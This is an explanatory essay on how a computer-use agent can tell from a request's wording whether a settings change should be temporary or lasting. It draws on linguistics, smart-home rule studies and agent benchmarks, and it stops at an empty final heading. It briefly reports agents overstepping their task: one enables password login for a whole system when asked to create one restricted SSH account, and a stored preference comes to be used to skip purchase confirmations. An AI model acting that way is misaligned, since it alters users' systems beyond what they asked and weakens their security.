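# How a request's wording tells a computer-use agent whether a change should be temporary or lasting

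## What a temporary change is, and how an agent can get it wrong

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a person's device or applications by clicking and typing, running commands, or calling actions that the device's maker has built in. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, gives Claude Cowork, OpenAI Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as current examples; they browse the web, manage files, write and run code, and use desktop programs. Changing a setting is among the simplest tasks a person can give them, but people rarely say how long the change should last, so the agent has to work that out from the wording.

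One user might ask an agent to "turn on dark mode for this screenshot", and another might ask it to "turn on dark mode". (Dark mode shows light text on a dark background.) The agent should flip the same switch for both users, and the second expects the display to stay dark. The phrase "for this screenshot" is the only clue that the first user expects the display to look the way it did before once the screenshot is taken.

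The *baseline* is the state of a setting before the agent changed it, and to *revert* is to put the setting back to its baseline. A *temporary change* is one the user wants undone after a certain time, event or occasion, called the *end condition*. In this example, the end condition is the moment the device saves the screenshot. A *lasting change* is one the user wants kept until they decide otherwise, even if that is soon. A *duration cue* is any word or phrase in the request that helps indicate how long the change should last, and a request without one is an *unqualified request*.

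The baseline is the state the user had before the change, which may not be the factory default. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) is a benchmark in which language models operate a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, a user who already has ocean sounds playing asks for fewer distractions while reading. Agents switched the sounds off and did not switch them back on. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter treat the sounds as the user's deliberate choice, so leaving them off was wrong.

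An agent can make the same kind of mistake with dark mode. Many devices have a third option that turns the display dark in the evening and light in the morning. If the user had that option on, an agent that switches to light mode after the screenshot leaves them with a display that no longer changes by itself. If the display was already dark, the agent should change nothing, and turning dark mode "back off" would leave the user with the wrong setting. The agent therefore needs to read the setting before changing it, because the old value may be lost afterwards.

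### Why a changed setting stays changed

Settings persist by design. When someone switches on dark mode, the operating system stores the new value and uses it again after every restart. It usually doesn't record why the user made the change or when it should end. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, write that desktop and phone tasks run through "persistent machine state". Information passes into a file, the clipboard or a system setting, and later steps may depend on changes that no longer show on the screen. This persistence lets each step of a task build on earlier ones, but it also means that leftover changes remain after the task ends.

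In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests, an agent takes one action at a time until it declares the task complete or reaches a limit of 50 steps, and then it stops. If the end condition for a temporary change is met during the task, as with the screenshot, such an agent can revert the change before it finishes. If the end condition is met later, say at the close of a two-hour meeting, the agent has to set up something that will act after it has stopped, such as a timer or a scheduled automation. Otherwise, the user has to notice and reverse the change themselves.

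Microsoft's agent in Windows Settings openly leaves that last job to the user. According to Microsoft's *Exploring Windows Settings*, a small model on the device matches a plain-language complaint ("my mouse pointer is too small") to a setting and suggests a change, which takes effect only if the user selects Apply. Microsoft says the change is easy to undo later. Microsoft's *Windows 11 is the home for AI on the PC* (2025) says that the agent can change hundreds of settings and that the user can undo any of these changes. This is a sensible design for a tool that only makes suggestions, but an undo button helps only users who remember that there is a change to undo.

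Researchers can avoid leftover changes by testing agents on machines they then discard, but a user's own laptop isn't reset between requests. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents on older office software, runs its tasks on fresh virtual machines (simulated computers that start from a clean state). Yet the project grew out of a concern about lasting changes. Specialists in healthcare, administration and other businesses had pointed out that a failed run may leave lasting side effects in files, records or application state.

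### Unwanted persistence and unwanted reversal

An agent can leave a change in place for too long or undo it too soon. *Unwanted persistence* is leaving a change in place when the user meant it to be temporary. For example, someone asks an agent to silence their phone for a dentist's appointment, the phone stays silent all evening, and they miss a call from their child's school. *Unwanted reversal* is undoing a change the user meant to keep. Someone whose eyesight is getting worse asks for larger text, but the agent treats this as a temporary need and shrinks the text again overnight. In the morning, the user can't read their messages.

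Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found that agents often leave temporary changes in place. A rule that agents always revert their changes would prevent this error, but it would also undo changes that users want to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 requests, 30 are for temporary changes and 70 for lasting ones. An agent that never reverts gets 30 wrong, all by unwanted persistence, while an agent that always reverts gets 70 wrong, all by unwanted reversal. If the proportions were swapped, the error counts would be too. Neither rule takes the request itself into account, so switching from one to the other only changes which users end up with the wrong setting.

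A rule of always reverting changes also doesn't specify when to revert them. "Turn on dark mode" gives no end condition, so the agent would have to invent one. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter say that after an open-ended request such as "disable background sounds", the agent is correct not to restore the original setting. They describe the hard part as "inferring temporariness from phrasing".

### Duration, standing instructions and breadth

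How long a change should last differs from how long the *instruction* applies. "Always use dark mode" applies to future tasks as well as the current one, so an agent that sets up the same user's new tablet next month should turn on dark mode there too.

Research on agent memory mostly concerns duration in this sense. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes a preference as "a standing instruction the agent applies". Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, trained a model to write notes about a user, each with a field for the situations in which it applies. When the user orders oat milk for one delivery only, the note records that limit, and the order does not affect later ones. In that example there is no setting to restore, and the only question is whether the agent should act on the same wish again.

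*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) sorts interactive AI systems by whether they act on a user's intent for the current turn only, with fading influence, or until the user revises or revokes it. The review covers tools for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, but not configuration tools. It therefore provides terms for describing how long a system keeps acting on an intent, but no direct evidence about how long a setting should stay changed.

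An instruction and the changes it calls for can last for different lengths of time. "Always take my screenshots in dark mode" holds indefinitely, but each change it calls for should last a few seconds. With "turn on dark mode", the agent has finished with the instruction as soon as the switch flips, and the change stays. One of the accounts that Ram and colleagues draw on, by Cohen and Levesque, treats an intention as a goal that an agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved, unachievable or no longer relevant. For "turn on dark mode", the goal is a dark screen, and the agent can drop it on success. For "turn on dark mode for this screenshot", the goal includes restoring the previous setting, so an agent that has recorded it as "dark mode on" will drop it too early.

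Confusing a temporary change with a lasting one can also spoil later tasks. An agent asked to turn on dark mode "for this screenshot" might store "prefers dark mode" and keep using it afterward. *Always-On Agents* describes a more serious case, in which a preference for fast checkout builds up over many turns until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirming a purchase.

Breadth is a separate matter again: how much of the device a change touches, from one document or application up to the whole system. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, report a case in which an agent had to edit the configuration of SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, so as to create one account with limited privileges. The agent switched on password login for the entire system. Presumably the user wanted the restricted account to last, so a lasting change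 was right, and the agent got the breadth wrong. (Jones and colleagues had slightly reworded an ordinary benchmark task in search of such failures. The case shows that an agent can do this, and gives no idea of how often one would.)

How broadly a change applies is often related to how long it lasts. A *scoped tool* affects one document, application or session rather than the whole device, and its effect often ends when the user closes that document, application or session. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter give the example of a user who can't read the small print on a PDF map. The phone's Magnifier enlarges that document for as long as the user needs it, whereas a larger system text size also alters other applications and stays in place. But a narrow change can also be lasting, and many programmers have kept a dark theme in one editor for years.

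| Request | How long the instruction holds | How long the change should last | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn on dark mode" | This once | Until the user decides otherwise | Whole device |
| "Turn on dark mode for this screenshot" | This once | Until the device saves the screenshot | Whole device |
| "Always take my screenshots in dark mode" | Every future screenshot | A few seconds each time | Whole device |
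| "Turn on dark mode in my code editor" | This once | Until the user decides otherwise | One application |

### Changes the user never asked for

In all four of those requests the user names the setting, but often users don't. For example, a user asks for their March bank statement, the bank's site opens it in a pop-up window, and the agent turns off the browser's pop-up blocker to get the file. The user wanted the file, and turning off the blocker was only a means of getting it.

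Duration cues help little here, because no word in "get me the March statement" concerns the blocker. The agent has to work out whether the result still depends on the change. Once the file is on the disk, nothing the user wanted depends on the blocker being off. The user never chose that state and may not know about it, so the agent should switch the blocker back on. Some changes that an agent makes to complete a task do have to stay. If the user asks for a nightly backup and the agent gives the backup program access to the disk, removing that access would make the first backup fail.

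Agents have a great deal of this kind of freedom. Jones and colleagues observe that people typically describe the state they want without spelling out how the agent may get there. In their SSH case, the user wanted an account, and the agent changed the login rules for the whole machine because it took that to be part of the job. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave. A pop-up blocker left off is a minor side effect. It can happen if the agent plans to turn the blocker back on as its last step but crashes before reaching it.

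It can be hard to tell whether a change is what the user requested or a means the agent chose. The user who wanted fewer distractions while reading never mentioned the ocean sounds, so the agent chose to switch them off as a means. But "while reading" indicates how long the whole arrangement should last, including the change to the sounds. Dark mode can also be either a requested change or a means. If the user says "turn on dark mode for this screenshot", they have requested the change. If they say "take a screenshot that will look right on a black slide", and the agent decides to use dark mode, the change is the agent's idea, and the user may not know that it involved their display settings.

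## Phrases that say how long a change should last

People can say how long a change should last by giving a length of time ("for an hour"), naming an end point ("until the call ends") or tying the change to an ongoing activity ("while I read"). They can also indicate that a change is temporary without saying when it ends ("for now"), or ask for it to last ("from now on", "permanently"). A phrase that names an occasion, such as "for this screenshot", is less explicit, because the agent has to work out when the occasion is over.

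| Type of cue | "Turn off notifications ..." | End condition | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured time | "for an hour" | One hour after the start | When the hour starts |
| End point | "until the call ends" | The end of the call | Whether a dropped call has ended |
| Accompanying state | "while I read" | The user stops reading | Whether a short break counts as stopping |
| Open-ended temporariness | "for now" | The user expects one but doesn't give it | When to turn notifications back on |
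| Durability | "permanently" | None | Whether the user's other devices are included |

### What "for an hour" measures

Linguists use phrases like "for an hour" to sort verbs. In the usual test, "for" goes with activities that have no built-in end point, and "in" goes with events that have one. The course slides *Temporal modification and event structure* give "Rafa swam for 20 minutes" as acceptable and "Rafa swam to the shore for 20 minutes" as unacceptable. "Turn off notifications for an hour" sounds normal, even though it should fail this test because the turning off is complete as soon as notifications are off. *A cross-linguistic investigation of the combinational possibilities of the 'for X time'* (2012) notes that some verbs for changes of state take such phrases in English, German and Greek, and that the standard verb classes can't explain this.

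A for-phrase can measure either an activity or the state that results from an event. Xposition, an online reference on the meanings of prepositions, gives the example "John went to the store for an hour", which means that John spends an hour at the store, however long the trip takes. In "John left the party for an hour", he is away for an hour and then comes back. With a different verb, the hour can measure the activity instead, so "John walked to the store for an hour" most naturally means that the walk took an hour.

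Hungarian has separate forms for two meanings of "for two hours". Kiefer (2009) points out in *Types of temporal adverbials and the fine structure of events* that *két órán át* gives the length of an ongoing event, while *két órára* gives the length of a resulting state. "The train stopped for two minutes" needs the ending *-ra* or *-re*, because the two minutes are the time the train stood still. English uses "for" in both cases, so the agent has to tell from the verb which meaning the user intends.

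In "turn off notifications for an hour", the hour must be the time that notifications stay off, because the other two possible readings make no sense for a switch. In one, the hour measures how long the agent spends flipping the switch. In the other, it measures a series of repeated actions. *For-Adverbials and Aspectual Interpretation* gives an example of the second reading, "Peter coughed for ten minutes", which describes one cough after another.

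This reading implies a second action that the user never mentions. When someone says that John left the party for an hour, listeners understand that he returned, although the sentence doesn't say so. Similarly, a request to turn off notifications for an hour implies that they will come back on. Because settings persist, someone has to turn them back on. The user gave the agent the whole job, including how long the change should last, so they presumably expect the agent to do this too.

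"For an hour" strongly implies that the change should end after an hour, but this isn't part of the phrase's literal meaning. According to the course slides, "for 20 minutes" normally means at least 20 minutes. If there is a prize for everyone who swam for 15 minutes, someone who swam for 20 gets one. Likewise, notifications that have been off all day have also been off for an hour. But a user who was happy to have them off all day would have had no reason to mention an hour, which rules out that reading. Sometimes the user does mean a minimum. If they say "stop the laptop going to sleep for an hour so the upload can finish", the hour is probably their guess at how long the upload will take, and they would rather the laptop stayed awake if it takes longer.

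An agent shouldn't treat every phrase like "for an hour" as a request to revert a change later. If a user says "tidy my desktop for an hour", the hour is how long the agent should spend tidying. It should then stop and leave the files where it put them, because moving them back would undo the work the user asked for.

With some verbs, a time phrase can't specify how long the result lasts. Kiefer notes that the Hungarian verb for "break" describes a change of state, but no time phrase can measure the state that follows. In English, "the vase broke for two hours" also sounds odd, presumably because broken vases don't mend themselves. An agent can use this oddness as a clue. "Delete my browsing history for an hour" makes no sense as a temporary deletion, so the user almost certainly means the history from the past hour.

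A for-phrase also doesn't specify when the period starts. Móia groups "for five minutes" with phrases that give a duration without placing it on the timeline. The period usually starts when the agent makes the change. But if a user asks at 2:40 to have notifications off for an hour, and their calendar shows a meeting from 3:00 to 4:00, they may well mean the hour starting at 3:00.

A user who asks for notifications to be off for an hour can also change their mind before the hour is up. *Result states in Hungarian* distinguishes between "actuality-based" and "intention-based" uses of phrases like *öt napra* ("for five days"), and the length given in a request can only be an intention. Suppose the user turns notifications back on after 20 minutes and then switches them off again for the night. A timer that turns them on at the end of the original hour would override the user's later decision.

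### "Until" and "while"

Kiefer describes until-phrases as setting a limit to an event without specifying its duration. "Until three o'clock" is the easiest duration cue for an agent to follow, because it gives a fixed time and the agent doesn't need to know when the period began. "Until the call ends" is just as clear, but the agent has to detect when the call ends, which could be in two minutes or two hours. If the call drops and the user redials, they probably still want notifications off. If the call never takes place, the end condition is never met.

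Dates can be ambiguous too. Someone who asks for an out-of-office reply "until Friday" may be back on Friday morning or may still be away that day.

"Until" can also mean "by" to people whose first language isn't English. In Hungarian, when the verb describes an event with a built-in end point, the phrase that Kiefer translates as "until two o'clock" gives the time by which the event is complete. A user who carries this pattern into English might write "turn on backups until Friday" and mean that backups should be running by Friday. An agent that takes the request literally would turn them off on Friday, when the user expects them to be running.

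"While I read" ties the change to a state, so the change should end when the state does. The agent gets no clock time, and many states have no clear start or end. A reader who puts the book down to make tea wouldn't want their phone to start buzzing as soon as they stand up. If they stop for the evening and resume the next day, it is unclear whether they expect the agent to turn notifications off again.

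"While" can also specify when the *agent* should act, rather than how long the result should last. Someone who says "while you're in Settings, turn on dark mode" expects dark mode to stay on after the agent leaves Settings. The clause can also describe the user's activity without limiting how long the change lasts. Someone who says "while I'm at lunch, install the update" wants the update to stay installed. The agent therefore has to consider what the change is for, as well as whose activity the clause describes. Installing the update during lunch keeps the work out of the user's way, but an update that lasted only as long as lunch would be useless.

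### "For now"

"For now" is the hardest of these cues to act on. If a user says "turn off notifications for now", the agent can infer that they expect them to come back on eventually, but it has no time or event to wait for. "Temporarily" and "for the time being" also give no end point, and "for a bit" implies a short period but not its length.

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn off notifications "for now". An agent that restores every temporary change before it finishes would turn them back on within seconds, which is clearly wrong. If the agent treats the change as lasting, the user gets what they want today, but notifications might still be off in a month.

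What "for now" means depends on the situation. Someone who says "turn off notifications for now" as they join a meeting probably means until the meeting ends, so the context supplies the end condition. Someone who is trying out colours and says "use the blue theme for now" means until they choose something else. The agent has no event to watch for, so it should leave the blue theme in place as it would a lasting change, although the user expects to decide soon.

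Sometimes "for now" limits how much the user is asking for, not how long the change should last. "Just turn on two-factor login for my email for now" means that the user's other accounts can wait. (Two-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code, as well as a password.) The user surely wants the protection to stay, and an agent that removed it later would leave the account easier to break into. The word "just" and the choice of one account out of several both hint that "for now" limits the scope of the request.

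These readings of "for now" are based on ordinary usage. The experiments that tested when people expect a change to end used rules that didn't contain the phrase, so there is no measurement of how often people mean each reading.

### "From now on" and "permanently"

"From now on" gives an instruction a start but no end. Like "always", it makes the instruction last, but each change the instruction calls for may still be brief. For example, if a user asks for screenshots to be taken in dark mode from now on, the agent may need dark mode only while it takes each screenshot.

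"Permanently" normally means that the agent should leave a change in place, not that it should use a more drastic method. A user who asks to turn an app's notifications off permanently wants the setting to stay off, and uninstalling the app would go too far. In a request to delete a file, however, "permanently" usually does refer to the method, because the user wants no copy left in the recycle bin.

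### When people expect a change to end

The more people disagree about what a phrase implies, the less reliably an agent can infer from it when a change should end. Some evidence comes from smart-home research that predates language-model agents. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) studied rules of the form "if this happens, then do that", which a system follows until someone removes them. IFTTT, the most popular service for such rules, already had millions of users.

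Huang and Cakmak distinguish between triggers that are *events*, such as the doorbell ringing, and triggers that are *states*, which go on for a while and then stop, such as rain. They call an action *sustained* if it puts a device into a new state that doesn't revert by itself. Turning on the lights is a sustained action, but brewing coffee isn't, because the machine finishes on its own. Changing a setting on a phone or laptop is also a sustained action.

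"If it is raining, turn the lights on" doesn't specify what should happen when the rain stops. In IFTTT, a sustained action stays in effect until a separate rule reverses it. Huang and Cakmak wanted to know whether people expect the action to last until then.

The first study had 60 participants in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Just over half had never programmed, and 90% had never heard of IFTTT. Participants read short rules and chose from a list when each action would end. They agreed that sending an email or brewing coffee would finish within minutes, but disagreed about when lights would turn off. When the trigger was an event (the doorbell rings, or it turns 10:00 am), an average of 56% said the lights would not turn off. When it was a state (it is raining, or it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm), only 33% said so.

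The paper's sentence reporting the 33% is missing a "not", so it reads as if these people said the light *would* turn off. The chart beside it makes the meaning clear, because it shows how many people said the lights would not turn off. There were 18 for the rain and 22 for the time window, an average of 20 out of 60.

Mentioning a state therefore seems to make people expect the change to end when the state does. But part of the difference may come from the answer choices. The choices for state triggers included the option that the action ends once the trigger is no longer true, and the choices for event triggers had no equivalent.

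In their second study, Huang and Cakmak tested whether writing rules would clear up the confusion. They had 42 people write their own rules in an interface modelled on IFTTT and then answer questions about rules they were given. For the rule "If the time is 6:00 pm, then turn the lights on", 39 people (93%) said that the lights would not turn off. For "If it is snowing, then turn the thermostat to 75 degrees F", 27 people (64%) said that the thermostat would not turn off, and the other 15 (36%) expected it to turn off as soon as the snow stopped.

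The gap between 93% and 64% is hard to interpret because one rule was about lights and the other about a thermostat, and people may well expect heating to shut itself off more than they expect lights to. Huang and Cakmak also worded the questions differently. They asked *whether* the lights would turn off if this were the only rule, and the other possible answers were 6:01 pm and midnight, which few people would find plausible. But they asked *when* the thermostat would turn off, which suggests that it will.

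The first study also included a rule that turned lights on at a set time, and only 36 of 60 people (60%) said the lights would stay on. The figure for the same kind of rule in the other study was 93%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, in both studies, more people expected the change to end automatically when the trigger was a state.

In one task, participants wrote their own rules to keep the thermostat off as much as possible, but at 72 degrees whenever the outside temperature was below 40. This takes two rules, one to set the thermostat and one to turn it off again. Of the 42 participants, 33 wrote the rule that sets it, and only 6 of those 33 also wrote the rule that turns it off.

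Huang and Cakmak think people probably left out the second rule because they believed the heating would stop by itself, but that can't explain every case. The rule that turns the thermostat off was left out by 27 people, and only 15 of all 42 participants later said that the thermostat in the snow question would turn itself off. So at least 12 of the 27 said, about a very similar rule, that the thermostat would stay on, and they may simply have forgotten to add the second rule.

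People worked from a description that called for the heating to go off again, but most of them wrote nothing that would turn it off. If a request to an agent has no end condition, that is therefore weak evidence that the person wants the change to last.

The studies can't show how often this happens with agents. The participants worked with standing rules for a home, whereas a request such as "turn off notifications while I read" is usually for one occasion. Huang and Cakmak also point out that the rules weren't the participants' own ideas, and that the results may depend on the exact wording. Someone talking to an agent chooses their own words for something they want, and may expect the agent to fill in what they leave out.

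Huang and Cakmak suggest that the interface could tell users whether an action will revert, and offer to create the rule that undoes it. They also suggest replacing "if" with "while" or "as long as" when the trigger is a state. One of their templates adds "otherwise" followed by the opposite action, so the rule itself contains the reversal. They left testing these ideas to future work.

### Later research on "if", "when" and "while"

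*Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming* (Andrao, 2025) reviews later research and describes none of it as a replication of these two studies. The closest is *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019), which showed 153 people a series of ready-made rules. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, including errors of timing and mistaken expectations about what the system would do. Most kinds of bug made a rule's behaviour harder to predict. This supports the general finding that people misjudge such rules, but provides no new figures for the lights or the thermostat.

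Other researchers have tested which words help people tell states from events, with mixed results. An observational study by Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) found signs that "when" and "while" help. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (2025), a study of 85 non-programmers, people tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states, but "when" helped them no more than "if" did. These studies are about recognising the kind of trigger, and someone can know that rain is a state without knowing whether the lights will go off when it stops.

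In *Understanding User Needs in Smart Homes and How to Fulfil Them*, Mattioli and Paternò provide some evidence of how people phrase such wishes on their own. They gave 34 students a week to write down automations they would like at home, first in their own words and then in a template. Among the 204 automations, "while" appeared six times, always to tie a sustained action to a condition, as in running the extractor fan while someone is cooking. But the students also used "if" for this.

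Six cases is a small sample, but they suggest that "while" in a rule is a good sign that the user wants the action to end when the condition does. The absence of "while" is much weaker evidence that the action should last, since a user who writes "if I'm cooking, turn on the fan" may also want the fan off afterwards.

A system can also lose this cue after the user supplies it. Andrao describes RuleBot, a conversational agent by Gallo and colleagues that looks for "if", "when" and "while" in a user's request, then repeats the rule back in a fixed template that uses only "if" and "when". A user who asked for the fan to run "while I'm cooking" would presumably get back a rule that begins with "if", and would have to notice that "while", which indicated when the fan should stop, was missing.

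## Requests that name a purpose or an occasion

"Turn on dark mode for this screenshot" names what the change is for, without giving a length of time or using "until" or "while". Xposition explains that such a short phrase can name a purpose because the thing after "for" can stand for an action that involves it. "I went to the store for eggs" means the speaker went there to buy eggs, and "for this screenshot" likewise means "to take this screenshot".

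A stated purpose affects how someone should carry out an instruction. In *Understanding Natural Language Instructions*, Di Eugenio collected 101 examples of stated purposes from a how-to book on wall coverings and two craft magazines. Someone who reads "place a plank between two ladders" could put it anywhere between them. If the instruction adds "to create a simple scaffold", the reader has to work out where the plank should go.

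A purpose can determine duration in the same way. Di Eugenio points out that in "Hold the cup under the spigot to fill it with coffee", the cup has to be held for as long as it is filling. Likewise, dark mode requested for a screenshot has to be on before the device captures the screen and stay on until the capture is finished.

A stated purpose gives a change a minimum duration but no maximum. People put down a full cup because holding it takes effort, whereas a setting stays changed without any. In *Purpose Clauses*, Cristofaro compares 170 languages and notes that the intended event always comes after the action and hasn't happened yet. That order leaves open what should happen to the result of the action after the intended event.

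*Rationale and Precautioning Clauses* (Dąbkowski and AnderBois, 2024) gives an example from A'ingae, a language of Ecuador and Colombia. Once someone has boiled water to kill germs, there is no reason to boil it again, but there is no reason to undo the boiling either. Similarly, if a user asks for dark mode so they can take a screenshot, their reason for the change is gone once they have the screenshot, but the agent needs further assumptions to conclude that it should turn dark mode off.

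### The argument for reverting

The inference from "for this screenshot" to a reversal depends on four premises:

1. The user wants dark mode only as a means of taking this screenshot.
2. One occasion serves that purpose, and the occasion ends.
3. The baseline was a state the user wanted.
4. Restoring the baseline costs less than leaving dark mode on.

If a user asks for dark mode for a screenshot, the agent should restore the old setting once the device has saved the screenshot. If dark mode was only for the screenshot, the user has no further reason to want it. But they might not mind keeping it, so the agent also has to assume that they prefer the old setting. Reverting is then worthwhile only if it takes less effort than it saves. For a screenshot it almost always does, because the agent flips one switch, while the user would have to notice the change and find the setting.

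Louisiana's law on loans similarly uses the purpose of a loan when no return date was set. According to the Louisiana State Legislature's *Retaking before or after conclusion of use or expiration of time* (2004), a lender who set no date may demand the thing back once the borrower has finished the use it was lent for. The parallel is loose, since the lender has to ask, while the agent would revert without a further request.

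All four premises are assumptions about the user and the device, and each of them is sometimes false.

### When the occasion only prompted the change

A user who says "Make the text bigger, I can't read this" is talking about one piece of text, but may want larger text from then on. If the problem is their eyesight, they will have it on the next page too.

Dąbkowski and AnderBois analyse "in order to" in terms of the goals a person has in mind for an action. The phrase marks the stated purpose as one of those goals but doesn't rule out others. A user who turns on dark mode in order to take a screenshot could also be planning to read in bed, so an agent that assumes the screenshot is the only purpose is going beyond what the user said.

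Phrases that name an occasion have the same gap. Xposition's examples include wearing costumes for Halloween and receiving a new bicycle for Christmas. People take off the costumes after Halloween but keep the bicycle after Christmas. A user who asks for a shared family calendar "for Christmas" may well want to keep it after the holiday.

A user who wanted dark mode in general would have had no reason to mention the screenshot, which is a good defence of the premise for that request. The defence is much weaker for "I can't read this", which gives the user's reason for asking but doesn't limit the request.

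When a user complains that they can't read the screen, the agent can consider whether the problem would return if the change were undone. It probably would if the user has poor eyesight, but not if the sun is shining on the screen. If only the small print in one document is hard to read, a scoped tool such as the Magnifier helps in either case.

### When the purpose comes up again

Someone writing a software manual may ask for dark mode "for this screenshot" and then need nine more screenshots, one every five minutes. An agent that turns dark mode on and off for each one switches the display 20 times in 45 minutes while the user is trying to work. If the agent leaves dark mode on until the last screenshot, it switches the display only twice, but the user spends the whole time in dark mode.

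Most people would prefer the two switches, but dark mode is still a temporary change. The user wants the old display back after the last screenshot instead of the first. When the occasions are further apart, the agent should revert after each one. A student who needs captions for a weekly lecture probably doesn't want them on every film they watch in between.

Some purposes are never finished. Dąbkowski and AnderBois mention a house that is white in order to meet the rules of a homeowners' association. It meets them only while it stays white. Similarly, if a user asks an agent to "turn on the screen lock to meet my company's security rules," the agent should leave the lock on, because the purpose is ongoing.

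### When nobody chose the baseline

A new phone arrives with hundreds of settings in place, and few owners go through them all. If the display was light only because the manufacturer shipped it that way, restoring it doesn't bring back anything the user chose. (The background sounds in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's reading scenario were different, because the user had set them up.)

People can want a setting they never chose. Someone who has used a light display for two years is used to it, and by asking for dark mode for one screenshot they have treated the light display as normal. The argument for switching back depends only on the user preferring the original setting to the changed one once the occasion is over.

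That weaker premise can fail as well. Suppose the text on a laptop has always been too small for its owner, who never knew they could enlarge it. They ask for larger text "for this form" but might be delighted to keep it. The agent can't tell this from the request, so reverting is still the better guess, ideally with a mention that larger text is available all the time, so the user can ask for it if the guess is wrong.

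Sometimes the baseline is a state hardly anyone would want. Suppose a user asks the agent to turn on the firewall, which blocks unwanted network connections, "for the café Wi-Fi". The firewall was off because an installer had disabled it months earlier. Turning it off again afterward would match the wording but leave the laptop exposed. The agent should leave it on and tell the user why, since an unneeded firewall does far less harm than a missing one.

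### When other work has come to depend on the change

A user asks an agent to turn on file sharing for a meeting so that colleagues can copy the slides. When the meeting ends, one colleague is halfway through copying a large video. If the agent turns file sharing off then, it will interrupt the transfer.

In this case, the agent should wait for the transfer to finish, check whether anyone is using the shared files, and then turn sharing off. The colleague's need is only a reason to delay that change. The agent doesn't need to check for users before reverting dark mode, because nobody loses work when a display changes colour.

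Loan law also recognises this kind of loss. In California, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1894*, a lender may demand a thing back at any time. But if the borrower relied on an agreed period and returning the thing early causes them a loss greater than the benefit they got from the loan, the lender must cover that loss. The rule applies to lenders who break an agreement, and an agent that reverts a change on time doesn't break one. Still, the rule illustrates that the harm from ending a temporary arrangement can depend on what people have built on it.

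The dependence may also last. If the colleagues start using the shared folder every day, file sharing has a new purpose that the original request doesn't cover, and the user may not know about it. The user should decide whether file sharing stays on. An agent that reverts promptly will seldom face this problem, because people have less time to start relying on the change.

### How the wording shifts the reading

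The premises are more plausible for some wordings than for others, and the difference can be as small as one word.

| Wording | Most likely reading | When to revert |
|---|---|---|
| "for this screenshot" | One screenshot | When the device has saved it |
| "for screenshots" | Every screenshot from now on | After each one, or after each batch |
| "for the presentation" | One presentation that the user has in mind | When it ends |
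| "for presentations" | Every presentation from now on | After each one |
| "so I can see better" | A need that may never end | When the user asks, unless the cause is clearly passing |
| "because guests are coming" | One visit | When the guests leave |

"This" refers to something the speaker can point to or has just mentioned. In "for this screenshot", it refers to a single screenshot, so the phrase no longer applies once the device has saved it. The user would have to say something like "for this kind of screenshot" to include later ones.

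Linguists call "screenshots" without "the", "these" or a number a *bare plural*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, a bare plural can be about a whole kind or about some particular members of it. "Tigers are striped" is about tigers in general, while "tigers are on the front lawn" is about a few tigers. One test is to add "usually". "Tigers are usually striped" means nearly the same as the original, but "tigers are usually on the front lawn" has a quite different meaning.

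Linguists devised the test of adding "usually" for statements, but it gives sensible results for requests too. "Turn on dark mode for screenshots" means much the same as "when I take screenshots, usually turn on dark mode", so it refers to screenshots in general and is a standing instruction. But adding "usually" to "turn on dark mode, I'm sending Ana screenshots" changes the meaning, so the user means the few screenshots they are about to send. The change should end with the last of them.

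General statements also allow exceptions. "Ravens are black" is true even though there are a few white ones. A user who asks for dark mode "for screenshots" has similarly left room for exceptions, so the agent shouldn't use dark mode for a screenshot meant to show light mode.

"The" with a singular noun can also refer to one thing or to a kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "the tiger is on the front lawn", about one tiger that the speaker and listener both have in mind, with "the tiger is striped". A user who says "for the presentation" almost certainly means one presentation and expects the agent to know which. Times of day are more ambiguous. "Use warmer screen colours in the evening" could mean tonight or every night, while "for the evening" sounds more like tonight.

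"So I can see better" names a purpose, but the purpose isn't a separate task like taking a screenshot. Di Eugenio distinguishes between actions that bring about the goal themselves, as flipping a switch turns on a light, and actions that only make the goal possible, so that the person still has to do something else. About 95% of the purposes in the craft instructions were of the kind where the action itself achieves the goal. (The share could easily be different in requests about settings.)

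The word "by" helps to tell a purpose from an occasion. "You see better by enlarging the text" makes sense, but "you take a screenshot by turning on dark mode" doesn't. When "by" fits, the user has the benefit only while the change is in place, which is a reason to keep the larger text until there is some sign that the user no longer needs it. The need may still be brief, though. "You can read this menu by enlarging the text" also makes sense, and the user may be done with the menu in a minute.

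"Because guests are coming" gives a reason, not a purpose. Cristofaro defines a purpose as something the action is meant to bring about, and turning off message previews doesn't bring guests to the house. The user mentions only the arrival, but the reason for hiding their messages lasts as long as the guests are there, so the agent should turn the previews back on when they leave.

When a user gives a reason for a change, how long the change should last depends a lot on whether the reason describes a passing state or a stable trait. Linguists distinguish descriptions such as "is drunk" or "is sick", which normally apply for a short time, from ones such as "is tall" or "knows French", which normally apply for years. "Make the text bigger because I'm tired" suggests a change for the evening, while "because I'm long-sighted" suggests a lasting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points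 out that the distinction isn't sharp, because someone with a chronic illness may be sick all their life.

A user can also list two actions without stating a purpose. Cristofaro notes that the same Mandarin sentence can mean "you knelt down in order to beg Zhang-san" or "you knelt down and begged Zhang-san", depending on the context. The English request "turn on dark mode and take a screenshot" is similarly ambiguous. The user may want dark mode for the screenshot, or may want two unrelated things. The order is some evidence that the two actions are connected, but this wording is a weaker reason to turn dark mode off afterward than "for this screenshot" would be.

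### Finding the end condition

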